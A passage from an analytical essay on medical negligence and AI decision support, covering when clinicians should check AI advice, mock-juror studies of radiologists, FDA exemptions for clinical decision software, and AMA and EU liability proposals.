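| Probability of overriding correct advice (w) | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Loss from a wrong override (M) | £100 | £10,000 |
| Expected gain from errors corrected | £2.40 | £120.00 |
| Expected loss from wrong overrides | £0.19 | £19.60 |
| Net value of the check | £2.21 | £100.40 |
| Cost of the check (C) | £4.00 | £4.00 |
| Is the check worthwhile? | No | Yes |

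The advice about apixaban is wrong half as often as the advice about the cream, but checking the apixaban advice is worth about 45 times as much. A clinician who skips the check on the cream is using her time sensibly.

Even a low rate of wrong overrides can outweigh the benefit of checking, because nearly all the advice is correct and any correct recommendation can be overridden by mistake. If w for apixaban rose from 0.2% to 1.2%, the expected loss from overrides would be £117.60, and the check would no longer be worth £4. Clinicians will rarely override good advice by mistake when they compare a patient's weight with a cut-off on the label, but they may do so often when they rethink a difficult diagnosis from scratch.

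In the dermatology experiment, d was about 34% and w about 10%. Compared with accepting every answer, the physicians' review prevented 31 errors and introduced 67. Even if the review had taken no time or money, it would have been worthwhile only if the errors it prevented were on average more than twice as harmful as those it introduced. A check against an outside source might have produced better results.

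The formula also helps decide how thorough a check should be. Suppose a 20-minute review of the research on apixaban would raise the detection rate from 60% to 70%. The extra ten percentage points are worth 0.10 × 0.02 × £10,000, or £20, but the extra 18 minutes cost £36. Reasonable care would require the two-minute check but not the 20-minute review.

Berz objects that clinicians cannot complete this kind of calculation with AI because they do not know the probability of an error in the case before them. That is often true, but they can instead work out how low the error rate would have to be for checking not to be worthwhile. With the invented figures, the rate for apixaban would have to be below about 0.4%, or one in 250. To show that, a hospital would need to audit around 750 cases without finding a single error. If nobody has such evidence, the clinician should check. For the cream,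 checking is worthwhile only if the error rate is above 7%.

No court would expect a doctor to do this arithmetic at the bedside, and putting a price on a haemorrhage is uncomfortable. English judges weigh the same factors without numbers. The formula is most useful to hospitals that must decide in advance which kinds of advice their staff should check, and how.

### Whether a check would have caught the error

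Even if a patient proves that her doctor should have checked, she still has to prove that a proper check would probably have exposed the error. Clyde & Co expect causation to be hard to prove when nobody can reproduce what the AI would have generated if used appropriately.

Low detection rates may weaken a negligence claim against a clinician who did not check. If competent clinicians who check find a certain kind of error only 30% of the time, the defendant can argue that a check would more likely than not have changed nothing. This argument is an inference from the ordinary rule of causation, not an established point of law. Oddly, it would mean that the harder a model's errors are to find, the less legal risk a doctor takes by not looking for them.

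*Bolitho* limits the argument. The doctor in that case failed to attend the child, so the House of Lords considered what would have happened if she had come. The family could succeed by proving either that she would have intubated the child or that any competent doctor would have had to. By the same reasoning, a doctor who did not check could not escape liability by claiming that she would have checked carelessly. Any competent check of an apixaban dose includes the patient's weight, so the woman who bled on 5 mg could probably prove that a competent check would have exposed the error, even if half the doctors in an experiment had missed it.

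Judges may also give little weight to a detection rate from an experiment, because it is an average over many errors and many clinicians. Berz describes judges as persistently reluctant to decide individual cases on population figures. Evidence about the specific AI answer in the case would be more persuasive. The barrister Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, reports the taskforce's view that experts can sometimes fill gaps in the facts by running experiments. An expert might give 20 clinicians the answer and records from the case, allow them a realistic amount of time, and count how many find the mistake.

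That experiment is possible only if someone has kept the question and the answer. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company*, an employer had failed to carry out required noise assessments, so the court looked more favourably on the employee's evidence. According to Mandagere, the taskforce suggests that courts could do the same where a professional should have recorded a decision about the reliability of an AI output. But in *Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan*, which Berz cites, the court refused to draw an inference from a missing call log because nobody had a duty to keep it.

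Courts could relax the causation rule. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services*, the House of Lords allowed claims by workers who could show only that their employers had materially increased their risk of disease. The taskforce suggests that the opacity of AI might lead courts to approach causation differently in some cases. The case for doing so seems weak when a clinician has failed to check a recommendation, because experts can usually test whether a check would have worked, whereas scientists could not determine which employer's asbestos had caused the disease in *Fairchild*.

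A patient's lawyers can also avoid the difficulty by alleging a different breach. If they argue that the doctor should have telephoned a cardiologist instead of asking a chatbot, the question becomes whether the cardiologist would have recommended the right dose, which is probable. The fact that errors are hard to detect may even help a claim against the tool's developer. According to Mandagere, the taskforce suggests that a developer may owe a duty if it should have known that errors in its output were likely to exist, to be hard for radiologists to detect, and to cause harm.

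### Hard cases

Suppose the woman on apixaban arrives at a hospital with bleeding in her brain, and the emergency doctor asks a model how to reverse the drug. A wrong answer could do enormous harm, which favours checking, but every minute of delay also does damage. Searching the literature would be unreasonable. Taking half a minute to consult the hospital's own reversal protocol would be worthwhile, especially if a nurse can prepare for treatment at the same time. In *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority*, a case about the care of a premature baby, one of the Court of Appeal judges said that courts should make allowance for doctors who have to do too many things at once in an emergency. That allowance would more readily excuse a doctor's hurried check than a hospital's failure to prepare a protocol.

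An emergency physician who asks a model what to prescribe for a rare blistering disease is unlikely to recognise a wrong answer, so telling her to check it would do little good. LSU Law Center states that physicians may be liable if they fail to obtain a consultation in a case outside their expertise. If she can reach a dermatologist in time, reasonable care means consulting one, whatever the model recommends. In a remote clinic with no specialist available, she has to choose between the model's advice and her own guess. Acting on the advice could then be reasonable, provided she confirms what she can, such as the dose and the patient's allergies, and prefers steps that a specialist can reverse later.

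A doctor who uses a consumer chatbot on her own phone has the weakest grounds for relying on an answer. Her hospital has not tested the chatbot, and the company may change the model without telling her. The chatbot may be more accurate than the product her hospital has bought, but she has no evidence of that for the question she is asking. She should act only on what she has confirmed elsewhere. Clyde & Co recommend that clinicians record why they used a chatbot, what they asked it, how they applied the output to the patient and why they agreed with it. Such a record would help a court, but it would not make up for an inadequate check.

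Sometimes a doctor checks carefully and still misses the error. Suppose she opens the apixaban label, reviews the woman's other medicines and finds a weight of 68 kg, recorded last week. A nurse had typed 68 instead of 58. The doctor prescribes 5 mg and the woman bleeds. The doctor made the right check, using a source she had good reason to trust, so she has probably not been negligent, although the hospital may be liable for the nurse's mistake. In *Wilsher*, a junior doctor put a catheter into a vein instead of an artery and asked a senior colleague to check it. The colleague missed the mistake, and the Court of Appeal held that the junior doctor had met his duty by asking. The apixaban case would be different if the woman were visibly tiny, because the doctor would then have had a concrete reason to doubt the record.

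A doctor can also reject correct advice for good reasons. Suppose the model recommends 2.5 mg because the notes list a weight of 58 kg. The doctor weighs the woman, gets 61 kg, and prescribes 5 mg as the label directs. She then has a serious haemorrhage, and it emerges that fluid from heart failure had added several kilograms to her usual weight. A responsible body of doctors would surely support using a weight measured that day, so the override was reasonable even though it turned out badly.

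If she had rejected the advice only because she distrusted computers, the result would depend on the tool. Berz would require a better explanation from a doctor who departed from a NICE-endorsed system. She had no duty to follow an ordinary chatbot's advice, and a court would ask only whether 5 mg was a defensible dose. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* warns that fear of liability could push physicians to defer to AI against their own judgement. Holding doctors liable for every override that proved wrong would add to that pressure and discourage them from acting on the errors their checks find.

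## How jurors and medical experts judge a clinician who checked

In many American malpractice cases, a jury decides whether the doctor acted reasonably after hearing from medical experts hired by each side. In Germany, judges try these cases without a jury, and the independent experts they appoint often have a decisive influence on the result, according to *Malpractice in Radiology*. Court-appointed experts also appear to have a strong influence in Italy. *Medical Liability*, a review of one year's judgments from the civil court of Rome, found that judges accepted the court-appointed expert's conclusions in 241 of 260 cases.

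Few malpractice claims reach a verdict. Wong, Parikh and colleagues examined 6,779 closed American claims in *Emergency Department and Urgent Care Medical Malpractice Claims 2001–15* (2021). Patients dropped or courts dismissed 65.9% of them, and another 22.8% settled. But Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer point out in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021) that the likely verdict influences what the two sides will settle for.

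Real cases involving AI are only starting to appear. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor, according to a September 2026 opinion article by Sokol that Sánchez cites. Researchers have therefore asked members of the public and doctors to judge invented cases.

### When the AI finds what the radiologist missed

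Michael Bernstein, a psychologist at Brown University, and colleagues published one such experiment in *NEJM AI* in 2025. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that 652 mock jurors read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed, and 682 read about one who had missed lung cancer. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of the case and asked whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. They counted a "no" as siding with the plaintiff.

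| What the mock jurors read | Sided with plaintiff, brain bleed | Sided with plaintiff, lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI flagged it, and 50% of its flags are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in all five versions, but compared with no AI, a correct AI flag raised the share who sided with the plaintiff by 16.6 percentage points for the brain bleed and 13.5 points for the cancer. When the AI also missed the abnormality, that share was close to what it was with no AI.

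A flag probably hurts the radiologist because it suggests that the abnormality was visible. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin on a similar problem that predates AI: it is hard to persuade jurors to excuse a specialist who missed an abnormality that they can see once it is pointed out. Another explanation, which Bernstein gives in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, is that people tend to think AI "is magic and gets everything perfect".

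The effect of disclosing error rates fits Bernstein's explanation. In the brain-bleed case, telling participants that half of the AI's flags were wrong cut the share siding with the plaintiff by 24 percentage points. In the cancer case, the share fell by less than six points, which could easily be due to chance with roughly 136 people reading each version.

These mock jurors may have drawn the wrong conclusion from the error rates. If half of an AI's flags are correct, a flagged patient has an even chance of a brain bleed, which is a good reason to get another opinion before ruling one out. The 1% error rate for all-clears can also be misleading. If 2% of scans show a bleed, a program that cleared every scan would be wrong in only 2% of its all-clears, and one that was wrong in 1% could still miss about half of the bleeds. To interpret either rate, jurors would need to know how common bleeds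 are and how many of them the AI finds.

### Reading the scan twice

In a later experiment, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, Bernstein's group varied what the radiologist did. In the scenario, a 50-year-old patient arrives at an emergency department with signs of a stroke. The treating doctor wants to give t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots but can worsen a brain bleed, so the patient first has a CT scan. The AI correctly flags the scan as abnormal, the radiologist reports no bleed, and the drug causes irreversible brain damage.

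The 282 participants read one of two versions. In the first, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's flag. In the second, the radiologist read it without AI, then again with the flag, and reached the same conclusion both times. The preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, reports that 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the plaintiff when the radiologist read the scan once, and 74 of 140 (52.9%) did when the radiologist read it twice. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) notes that the second figure is close to the result for a radiologist who used no AI, although the two results come from separate experiments.

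In one respect, the radiologist who read the scan twice did worse, because they missed the bleed again after seeing the AI's flag. The patient's injury was the same in both cases. The mock jurors may have given credit for the extra effort, or they may have concluded that a bleed missed twice must have been hard to see. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that a single reading may look like passive deference to the AI, but that description fits poorly because the radiologist who read the scan once had overruled the AI.

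The experiment also doesn't show whether the difference came from reading the scan twice or from forming an opinion before seeing the AI's result, because the second radiologist did both. A third group, in which the radiologist read the scan twice with the AI's flag visible both times, would help separate the two effects. The distinction matters to hospitals because a radiologist can record a first impression before seeing the AI's result without doing two full readings.

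### Accepting or rejecting a recommendation

Tobia and colleagues studied treatment advice, using a scenario from a 2019 paper by the legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen. Those scholars had argued that doctors would run a greater legal risk if they followed an AI's advice to depart from standard care, because the law favours such care. In the scenario, a hospital's AI system recommends a dose of chemotherapy for a woman with ovarian cancer. The dose is either the standard one or five times as high, the doctor either accepts or rejects the advice, and the treatment harms the patient. In March 2020, the researchers asked about 2,000 US adults to rate one version each. They excluded people who failed comprehension checks, which left 1,356.

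Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the study with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They told the physicians to imagine being the medical expert in a malpractice case, and the others to imagine being jurors. Everyone rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed that other reasonably careful practitioners could have made the same decision. The table gives the average ratings from both studies.

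| AI's advice and doctor's response | Dose the patient received | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, accepted | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard, rejected | Nonstandard | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Nonstandard, accepted | Nonstandard | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard, rejected | Standard | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

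(Tacconelli and colleagues' paper prints the 6.07 as 60.07, which is impossible on this scale.)

All the groups rated accepting standard advice as more reasonable than rejecting it. For nonstandard advice, Tacconelli and colleagues found that ratings of acceptance and rejection were statistically equivalent in all three of their samples. A doctor who kept to the standard dose against the AI's advice was therefore not clearly judged more reasonable than one who followed it, contrary to what one would expect from the 2019 paper.

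In 2020, US adults rated both the standard and the nonstandard dose 1.22 points higher when the AI had recommended that dose than when it had advised something else. In 2023, the difference was 0.42 points for each dose. The pattern replicated, but the AI's recommendation had about a third as much effect. Perhaps people had become more used to AI and its mistakes, though the two studies cannot show why the effect shrank.

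The researchers treated two ratings as equivalent if they could rule out a difference of half a standard deviation, or about 0.8 points. That limit is generous, since US adults' ratings for accepting and rejecting standard advice in 2023 differed by only 0.71 points. The confidence intervals are more informative. For nonstandard advice, the US interval runs from 0.1 points in favour of rejecting it to 0.36 points in favour of accepting it, so any difference is probably small. The German physicians' interval extends to 0.67 points in favour of accepting it, so they may have a real preference.

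The physicians were also more lenient than either group of laypeople, and they rated a doctor who accepted nonstandard advice as highly as one who accepted standard advice. This could matter in German courts, where a physician's opinion often decides whether there was a breach. But the physicians were volunteers from four university hospitals, there were fewer of them than the researchers had hoped for, and they may have had less forensic experience than court-appointed experts.

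American clinicians were less generous in another study. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, asked 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins to rate a doctor treating a patient with diabetes. The average rating for clinical skill was 5.93 out of 7 when the doctor used no generative AI, 4.99 when the doctor used it to verify a decision already made, and 3.79 when it was the main tool for making the decision. These ratings measure reputation, and a doctor with a poor reputation can still meet the standard of care. They also reflect whether the doctor used AI at all, whereas every doctor in the chemotherapy studies had received AI advice.

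### What the mock cases leave out

None of the chemotherapy scenarios varied whether the doctor had checked the AI's advice. A doctor who accepted it after reading the relevant trials would have looked the same as one who accepted it after only glancing at it. The studies measure reactions to a doctor agreeing or disagreeing with AI, and only the double-reading experiment varied anything like a check.

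The researchers told participants which dose was standard, but in a real trial the parties would probably also argue about that. If the woman on apixaban sued over the 5 mg dose, her expert would explain that the standard dose for someone of her age and weight was 2.5 mg, so the doctor could not count on getting credit for following standard advice.

The participants read a short description and answered without hearing rival experts or discussing the case with other jurors, either of which could have changed their minds. It is also hard to know how a half-point difference in average reasonableness ratings would affect a jury's verdict.

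The imaginary AI tools flagged scans or recommended doses, and the hospital used the chemotherapy system routinely. Participants might react differently to a doctor who had typed a question into a chatbot on her phone. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested reactions to generative AI, using four scenarios and 199 mock jurors. One scenario involved a harmful weight-loss plan, but none involved a malpractice claim. Of the participants, 36% assigned some fault to the AI. When the researchers told them that an AI system cannot legally be at fault, some of that blame moved to the victim or to the person who had used the AI. In a malpractice case, the user would often be the doctor.

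Every patient in the malpractice experiments was harmed, as a negligence claim requires. The experiments therefore include no doctor who rejected wrong advice and saved the patient. Such cases don't reach court either, so jurors see an override only when the patient was harmed.

### Checks that look careful and checks that work

A visible check leaves something a juror can later see, such as a second reading or a signed note, while an effective check catches errors. Checks are often both, but in the double-reading experiment the second reading caught nothing and still reduced the share of jurors siding with the plaintiff by 22 percentage points.

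The participants' judgment may have been reasonable, because breach depends on how a doctor behaved, and someone who looks twice has taken more care. A first reading without AI may also make a radiologist less likely to adopt the AI's mistakes. But that benefit is still only presumed, and Bernstein says in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) that more research is needed on how such workflows affect accuracy.

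Suppose that radiologists at a hospital miss 40 brain bleeds that its AI had flagged, that every one of these patients is harmed and sues, and that real jurors decide as the mock jurors did. The detection figures below are invented:

| Type of check | Patients harmed | Verdicts against the radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| One reading | 40 | 30 |
| A second reading that catches no bleeds | 40 | 21 |
| A second reading that catches 4 bleeds | 36 | 19 |
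| A check that catches 20 bleeds but does not impress jurors | 20 | 15 |

The useless second reading prevents nine adverse verdicts but helps no patients. The check that catches 20 bleeds helps patients and also prevents more adverse verdicts, because patients who are not harmed do not win lawsuits. A hospital that knew how many errors each check caught would have a financial reason to choose the effective one.

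Hospitals seldom know this detection rate, because measuring it takes many cases with known answers. It is easier to confirm that a doctor signed a form, so a hospital worried about lawsuits may require a note that the doctor has "reviewed and agreed with" each recommendation. Sánchez points out that a doctor can satisfy a requirement for human oversight by countersigning advice without examining it. Such a note might still look better in court than no note.

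### Deference and extra tests

A doctor who follows the AI may look more reasonable than one who overrules it, even when overruling it is better for patients. In *How much can potential jurors tell us about liability* (2021), a commentary on the chemotherapy study, Price and his co-authors argue that if the law shields doctors who use AI tools, doctors will be more likely to rely on those tools even when the recommendations are counterintuitive. Tobia and colleagues respond to a similar worry by arguing that a doctor who is extremely confident that the advice would harm a patient should let that outweigh the legal advantage of accepting it, but clinicians are often less certain than that.

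For radiologists, the safest response to a doubtful AI flag may be to order another test. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* quotes Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, who says that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI because it will count against them if they are wrong. The follow-up can cause patients anxiety and discomfort, and everyone shares the expense. In one study of chest X-rays, *Navigating the Spectrum*, AI alone reported 1.7 times as many positive findings as radiologists who used it. If the radiologists had deferred to every flag, many more patients could have faced extra CT scans and, at worst, unnecessary procedures.

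Doctors practise defensive medicine when they choose care to protect themselves from lawsuits. *Defensive medicine in dermatological practice* distinguishes assurance behaviour (providing extra services of little clinical value) from avoidance behaviour (withholding risky treatment or turning away risky patients). It cites a survey of doctors in training in Chicago, in which 96% of third-year residents reported assurance behaviour and 43% reported occasional avoidance. It is unknown whether AI makes either more common. Sánchez considers it plausible that AI increases defensive testing but found no study that had examined this.

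In a small experiment, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023, *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*) had radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, once without AI and three times with results that supposedly came from an AI. Eight of these results wrongly flagged a healthy patient. Without AI, the five radiologists in the analysis recommended an unnecessary follow-up scan for these patients 51.4% of the time. With the wrong flags, they did so 80.5% of the time when they believed the hospital would delete the AI's result and 86.0% of the time when they believed it would stay in the patient's file.

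The researchers suspected that radiologists see agreement as the safer choice when a record exists. But with five radiologists and eight patients, the 5.5-point difference is about two readings out of 40, and nobody faced a real lawsuit. Fear of liability can explain only a small part of the increase, because most of it occurred even when the radiologists expected that the AI's result would not be kept.

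Doctors could also protect themselves by not using AI. In the brain-bleed case, a radiologist who missed the bleed without AI lost 56.3% of the time, compared with 72.9% for one who had overruled a correct AI flag. But those figures apply only after a miss, and AI may prevent some misses. If it prevented more than about 23% of them, radiologists who used it would lose fewer cases in total, even if the AI had flagged every remaining miss.

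## Who is made responsible for checking

After an error has harmed a patient, jurors and medical experts decide who should have caught it. Regulators, licensing boards and legislatures assign responsibility for checking in advance, mostly to the clinician. In the United States, a federal rule exempts some software from medical device regulation only if clinicians can check its advice.

### The exemption for software that clinicians can review

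The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its developer intends it to support diagnosis or treatment. In December 2016, Congress took some of this software out of the agency's hands through the 21st Century Cures Act. In the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency explains how it interprets the exemption. Software has to meet all four of these criteria:

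1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests or patterns such as heart tracings.
2. It works from medical information, such as symptoms, test results, guidelines and drug labels.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to health professionals, not patients.
4. It is meant to let the professional "independently review the basis" for each recommendation, and so not rely primarily on it when deciding about a patient.

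Software that meets all four criteria is not a device, and its developer can sell it without showing the FDA any evidence that it works. AI that reads X-rays fails the first. A language model that answers typed questions can usually meet the first two, so its status depends mainly on the third and fourth.

Critics of the FDA's 2022 interpretation, including the current chair of the Senate's health committee, argued that it added conditions the statute did not contain, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The FDA issued revised guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced it on 29 January. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the agency did not ask for public comment first, which they call unusual for changes of this size. In September 2026, the FDA's website still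 listed the 29 January version as final.

### What the clinician should see

To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers give the clinician four kinds of information:

- what the software is for, who should use it and for which patients
- what data it needs, how to obtain them and how good they have to be
- how the developer built and validated it, in plain language, including the data behind it and the results of clinical studies
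- the facts about this patient that bear on the recommendation, and anything missing, corrupted or unexpected in the data.

The last item would have helped in the apixaban case. One of the FDA's examples is a program that lists treatments for kidney failure. It shows how the patient's details match the guideline's criteria and whether any expected information is missing from the record. An apixaban tool built the same way would show that the woman is 82, her creatinine is normal and her weight is missing. A doctor who had never heard of the weight criterion would then know to weigh her.

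The guidance is not binding, and developers may use other methods if professionals can still review the basis for the advice. Some of its recommendations are hard for developers of language models to comply with. A developer can describe the studies behind a stroke-risk score in a page or two, but a general language model has learned from an enormous range of text, and a doctor could not work out from any description of that text where a particular answer came from. Retrieval helps, because the developer can at least show the passages the model was given.

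The American Medical Association (AMA), the country's largest physicians' group, wants similar information for its members. In *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*, the AMA promises to promote tools that give physicians enough detail to make sound decisions. That detail may include data sources and a grade for the strength of the evidence.

### Single recommendations and urgent decisions

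Under the third criterion, software may offer a list of options, even a ranked one, but not a specific output or directive. The January guidance added an exception. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules, although the software is still legally a device. The agency's examples include software that recommends a specific antibiotic and software that gives a single diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable.

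This exception could cover much of what clinicians ask language models. Only one dose of apixaban is right for the woman in the example, so a tool that recommended a single dose might well qualify for it. But someone has to know that only one option is appropriate, and the clinician cannot tell this from a single answer, because a model that has overlooked the alternatives also gives one. A list that included both 5 mg and 2.5 mg would at least have given the clinician a clue that something determines the choice.

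The FDA treats urgent decisions more strictly. In its view, software for critical, time-sensitive tasks fails the fourth criterion because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice. A program that predicts a patient's long-term risk of heart disease can avoid enforcement, but one that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours remains subject to it. The FDA's Aneesh Deoras added at a public meeting in March 2026, recorded in the agency's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), that some predictions of harm within 24 hours could still meet the criterion. Use in acute care does not by itself make software a device.

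All of this depends on what the developer intends the software to do. An emergency doctor who asks a general medical chatbot how to reverse apixaban is making a time-critical decision, but the developer may have designed and marketed the chatbot for looking up evidence when there is no rush. The exemption could then cover the chatbot even though she has little time to check its answer.

### What the FDA leaves open about language models

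The guidance has no section on generative AI and lists AI techniques only as one example of a method a developer might describe. When asked at the March meeting how the fourth criterion applies to large language models, Deoras replied that such software "may meet this criterion if it can sufficiently enable" a professional to review the basis for its recommendations.

That answer does not settle what counts as sufficient. A model's explanation of its own advice is weak evidence. Citations are more useful, but the FDA has not said whether a link to a 40-page guideline is enough or whether the developer must show that the guideline supports the recommendation.

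It is also unclear whether anyone has to test clinicians' ability to review the advice. Under the guidance, developers "may need to perform usability testing", but Deoras said the FDA has no specific recommendations about which tests would be adequate. The agency may ask for test results if it doubts that a product qualifies. Developers could design a suitable test without much difficulty by copying the experiments researchers have used to count how many errors clinicians catch.

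Many products would probably do badly, given how many errors clinicians missed in those experiments. In its guidance, the FDA defines automation bias and warns that clinicians may fail to act because no software prompted them. But it mainly concludes that urgent uses should not qualify for the exemption, whereas clinicians in the experiments often missed errors when there was no emergency.

The exemption therefore depends on clinicians having an opportunity to review the recommendation, but developers do not have to show that clinicians can do so successfully. This matters more because the FDA has not examined the exempt products. A hospital can sensibly ask its doctors to check less when a tool has passed thorough tests, whereas the exemption treats the doctor's check as a reason not to require outside tests.

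Even so, there are good reasons for light regulation of tools that help doctors look things up. Doctors have always used textbooks and reference websites that no regulator approved, and full review of every update could keep better versions from patients for months. If developers withdrew exempt products, some doctors would turn to consumer chatbots, which might be worse. These reasons are weaker for a product that recommends one treatment for one patient.

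Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* that the FDA is considering whether AI-enabled devices need a new regulatory framework. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the agency to keep its current approach to generative AI and avoid monitoring requirements that ignore a product's actual risk. The AMA has called for oversight based on risk. Any new framework for devices would not cover software that the Cures Act exempts, unless the FDA or Congress also narrowed the exemption.

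### Medical boards, state laws and the European Union

The Federation of State Medical Boards represents the bodies that license and discipline American doctors. Its 2024 policy on AI holds the physician ultimately responsible. Physicians should be ready to explain why they followed a model's advice and should document their reasons when they depart from it.

According to Law360, Jesse Ehrenfeld of the AMA objected that the federation had created a new duty and would make physicians "solely liable" for harm. He would place responsibility on whoever can best reduce that harm. Harvard law professor Glenn Cohen was also surprised by the emphasis on physicians and suggested that hospitals should bear some liability if they buy or introduce AI badly.

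However, a doctor can be ultimately responsible for a decision without being solely liable for the harm that follows. For example, a surgeon can be responsible for the decision to operate while the maker of a faulty implant pays the damages. Medical boards can suspend a doctor's licence, but they do not decide who compensates a patient, so the federation's policy would affect a negligence case mainly as evidence of what the profession expects.

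Some state laws require professionals to review what AI produces. Under Texas's Senate Bill 1188, which took effect in September 2025, practitioners may use AI to recommend a diagnosis or treatment only if they review the records it creates, following the state medical board's standards for records. They must also tell patients they are using AI. An Illinois law from August 2025 bars therapists from using AI to generate treatment plans unless a licensed professional reviews and approves the plans.

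These laws specify who must review the output, but not what they should compare it with. A Texas doctor who reads an AI-drafted plan for 5 mg of apixaban and finds nothing odd has reviewed it, but a court would still have to decide whether she met the standard of care.

The European Union's AI Act divides responsibility more evenly between developers and the organisations that use their systems. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes understanding their limits, staying alert to automation bias and overriding their output. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A hospital that gave a doctor 30 seconds per recommendation might struggle to show that she had a real chance to oversee the system.

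None of this applies to medical devices yet. Sánchez explains that an amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties for AI in products such as medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028. For stand-alone high-risk systems, the date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. A chatbot that its developer does not offer for medical use may fall outside the high-risk rules, even if doctors use it every day.

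The UK's General Medical Council, which regulates doctors, holds them responsible for decisions that AI has influenced. An article in Pulse, a magazine for general practitioners, advises doctors to verify the medical information an AI tool generates and warns that they may be liable if they act on inaccurate advice.

### The AMA's framework and its call for protection

In October 2026, the AMA published its own liability framework. Vaidya (2026) writes in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* that it gives physicians, developers and healthcare organisations distinct responsibilities and holds each accountable for its own part. Muoio (2026) reports in *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* that the framework covers decisions and actions as well as failures of the technology.

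The AMA also targets indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). Under these clauses, one party agrees to cover the other's legal losses. A hospital that signs one in a vendor's favour could have to pay for a defect it had no way of finding.

In November, the AMA went further and called for federal and state laws to protect physicians. Bettelheim describes what it wants from each party:

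| Party | The AMA's position |
|---|---|
| Physicians | No liability when an AI product injures a patient although the physician used it as intended |
| Developers | Must carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance |
| Hospitals, insurers and vendors | Responsible for harmful errors when they require the use of a particular product |

The AMA's argument is strongest when a hospital makes a tool compulsory, because doctors then lose their usual option of not asking for advice they cannot check. The AMA also gives the example of a plausible treatment recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, where the doctor may be unable to verify what data the system used. A doctor could read such a recommendation carefully and find nothing wrong with it.

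The Medical Protection Society, which supports doctors facing negligence claims, makes a similar argument in the UK. It accepts that the NHS should use AI but argues that doctors should not automatically bear liability when a tool that someone else developed, supplied or introduced contributes to harm. Pulse reports that the health department has promised to review the society's recommendations.

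### The case against a shield

Protecting doctors from lawsuits could make them less careful. A doctor who cannot be sued for missing an error has one less reason to spend two minutes checking the drug label. The effect might be modest, because she would still have other reasons to check, including concern for her patient and the risk of losing her licence. But the doctors most likely to become less careful are those who were already inclined to skip the check.

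Patients could also lose compensation. Suppose a court values an injury at $1 million and finds the doctor 30% at fault, the hospital 20% and the developer 50%, in a state where each defendant pays only its own share. The patient can ordinarily recover the full $1 million. If the law shields the doctor from liability, the patient recovers $700,000. If the developer also avoids liability because its contract left every decision to the doctor, the patient recovers $200,000. Compulsory insurance would not solve this, because it ensures that a developer can pay but not that a court will find it liable. A legislature could prevent the loss by adding the doctor's share to what the other defendants owe.

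The phrase "as intended" causes another problem, because developers of exempt software must intend clinicians to review the basis for its advice. A doctor who accepted the advice without reviewing its basis would arguably not have used the software as intended, and would lose the shield. A doctor who reviewed it properly and still missed the error has probably met the standard of care anyway. For exempt software, the shield might therefore add little beyond sparing careful doctors the cost of a lawsuit, unless courts took "as intended" to mean only using the product for the right kind of patient.

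Supporters can reply that liability prevents harm only if it falls on someone who can do something about the error. Making a doctor pay for a mistake she could not have found does not make the next patient safer, and it may discourage her from using a tool that is better than her unaided judgment. That is a good argument against automatic liability. But liability under ordinary negligence law already depends on whether the doctor behaved reasonably, so a doctor who had no realistic way to find an error has a defence without any new law.

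Most organisations in this debate want someone else to take more of the responsibility. Doctors' groups name developers and hospitals. According to Bettelheim, hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor their systems' performance, because flaws in a "black box" are hard to identify. A more useful question is which of them could find a given error.

### What each party can check

| Party | Can check | Can rarely check |
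|---|---|---|
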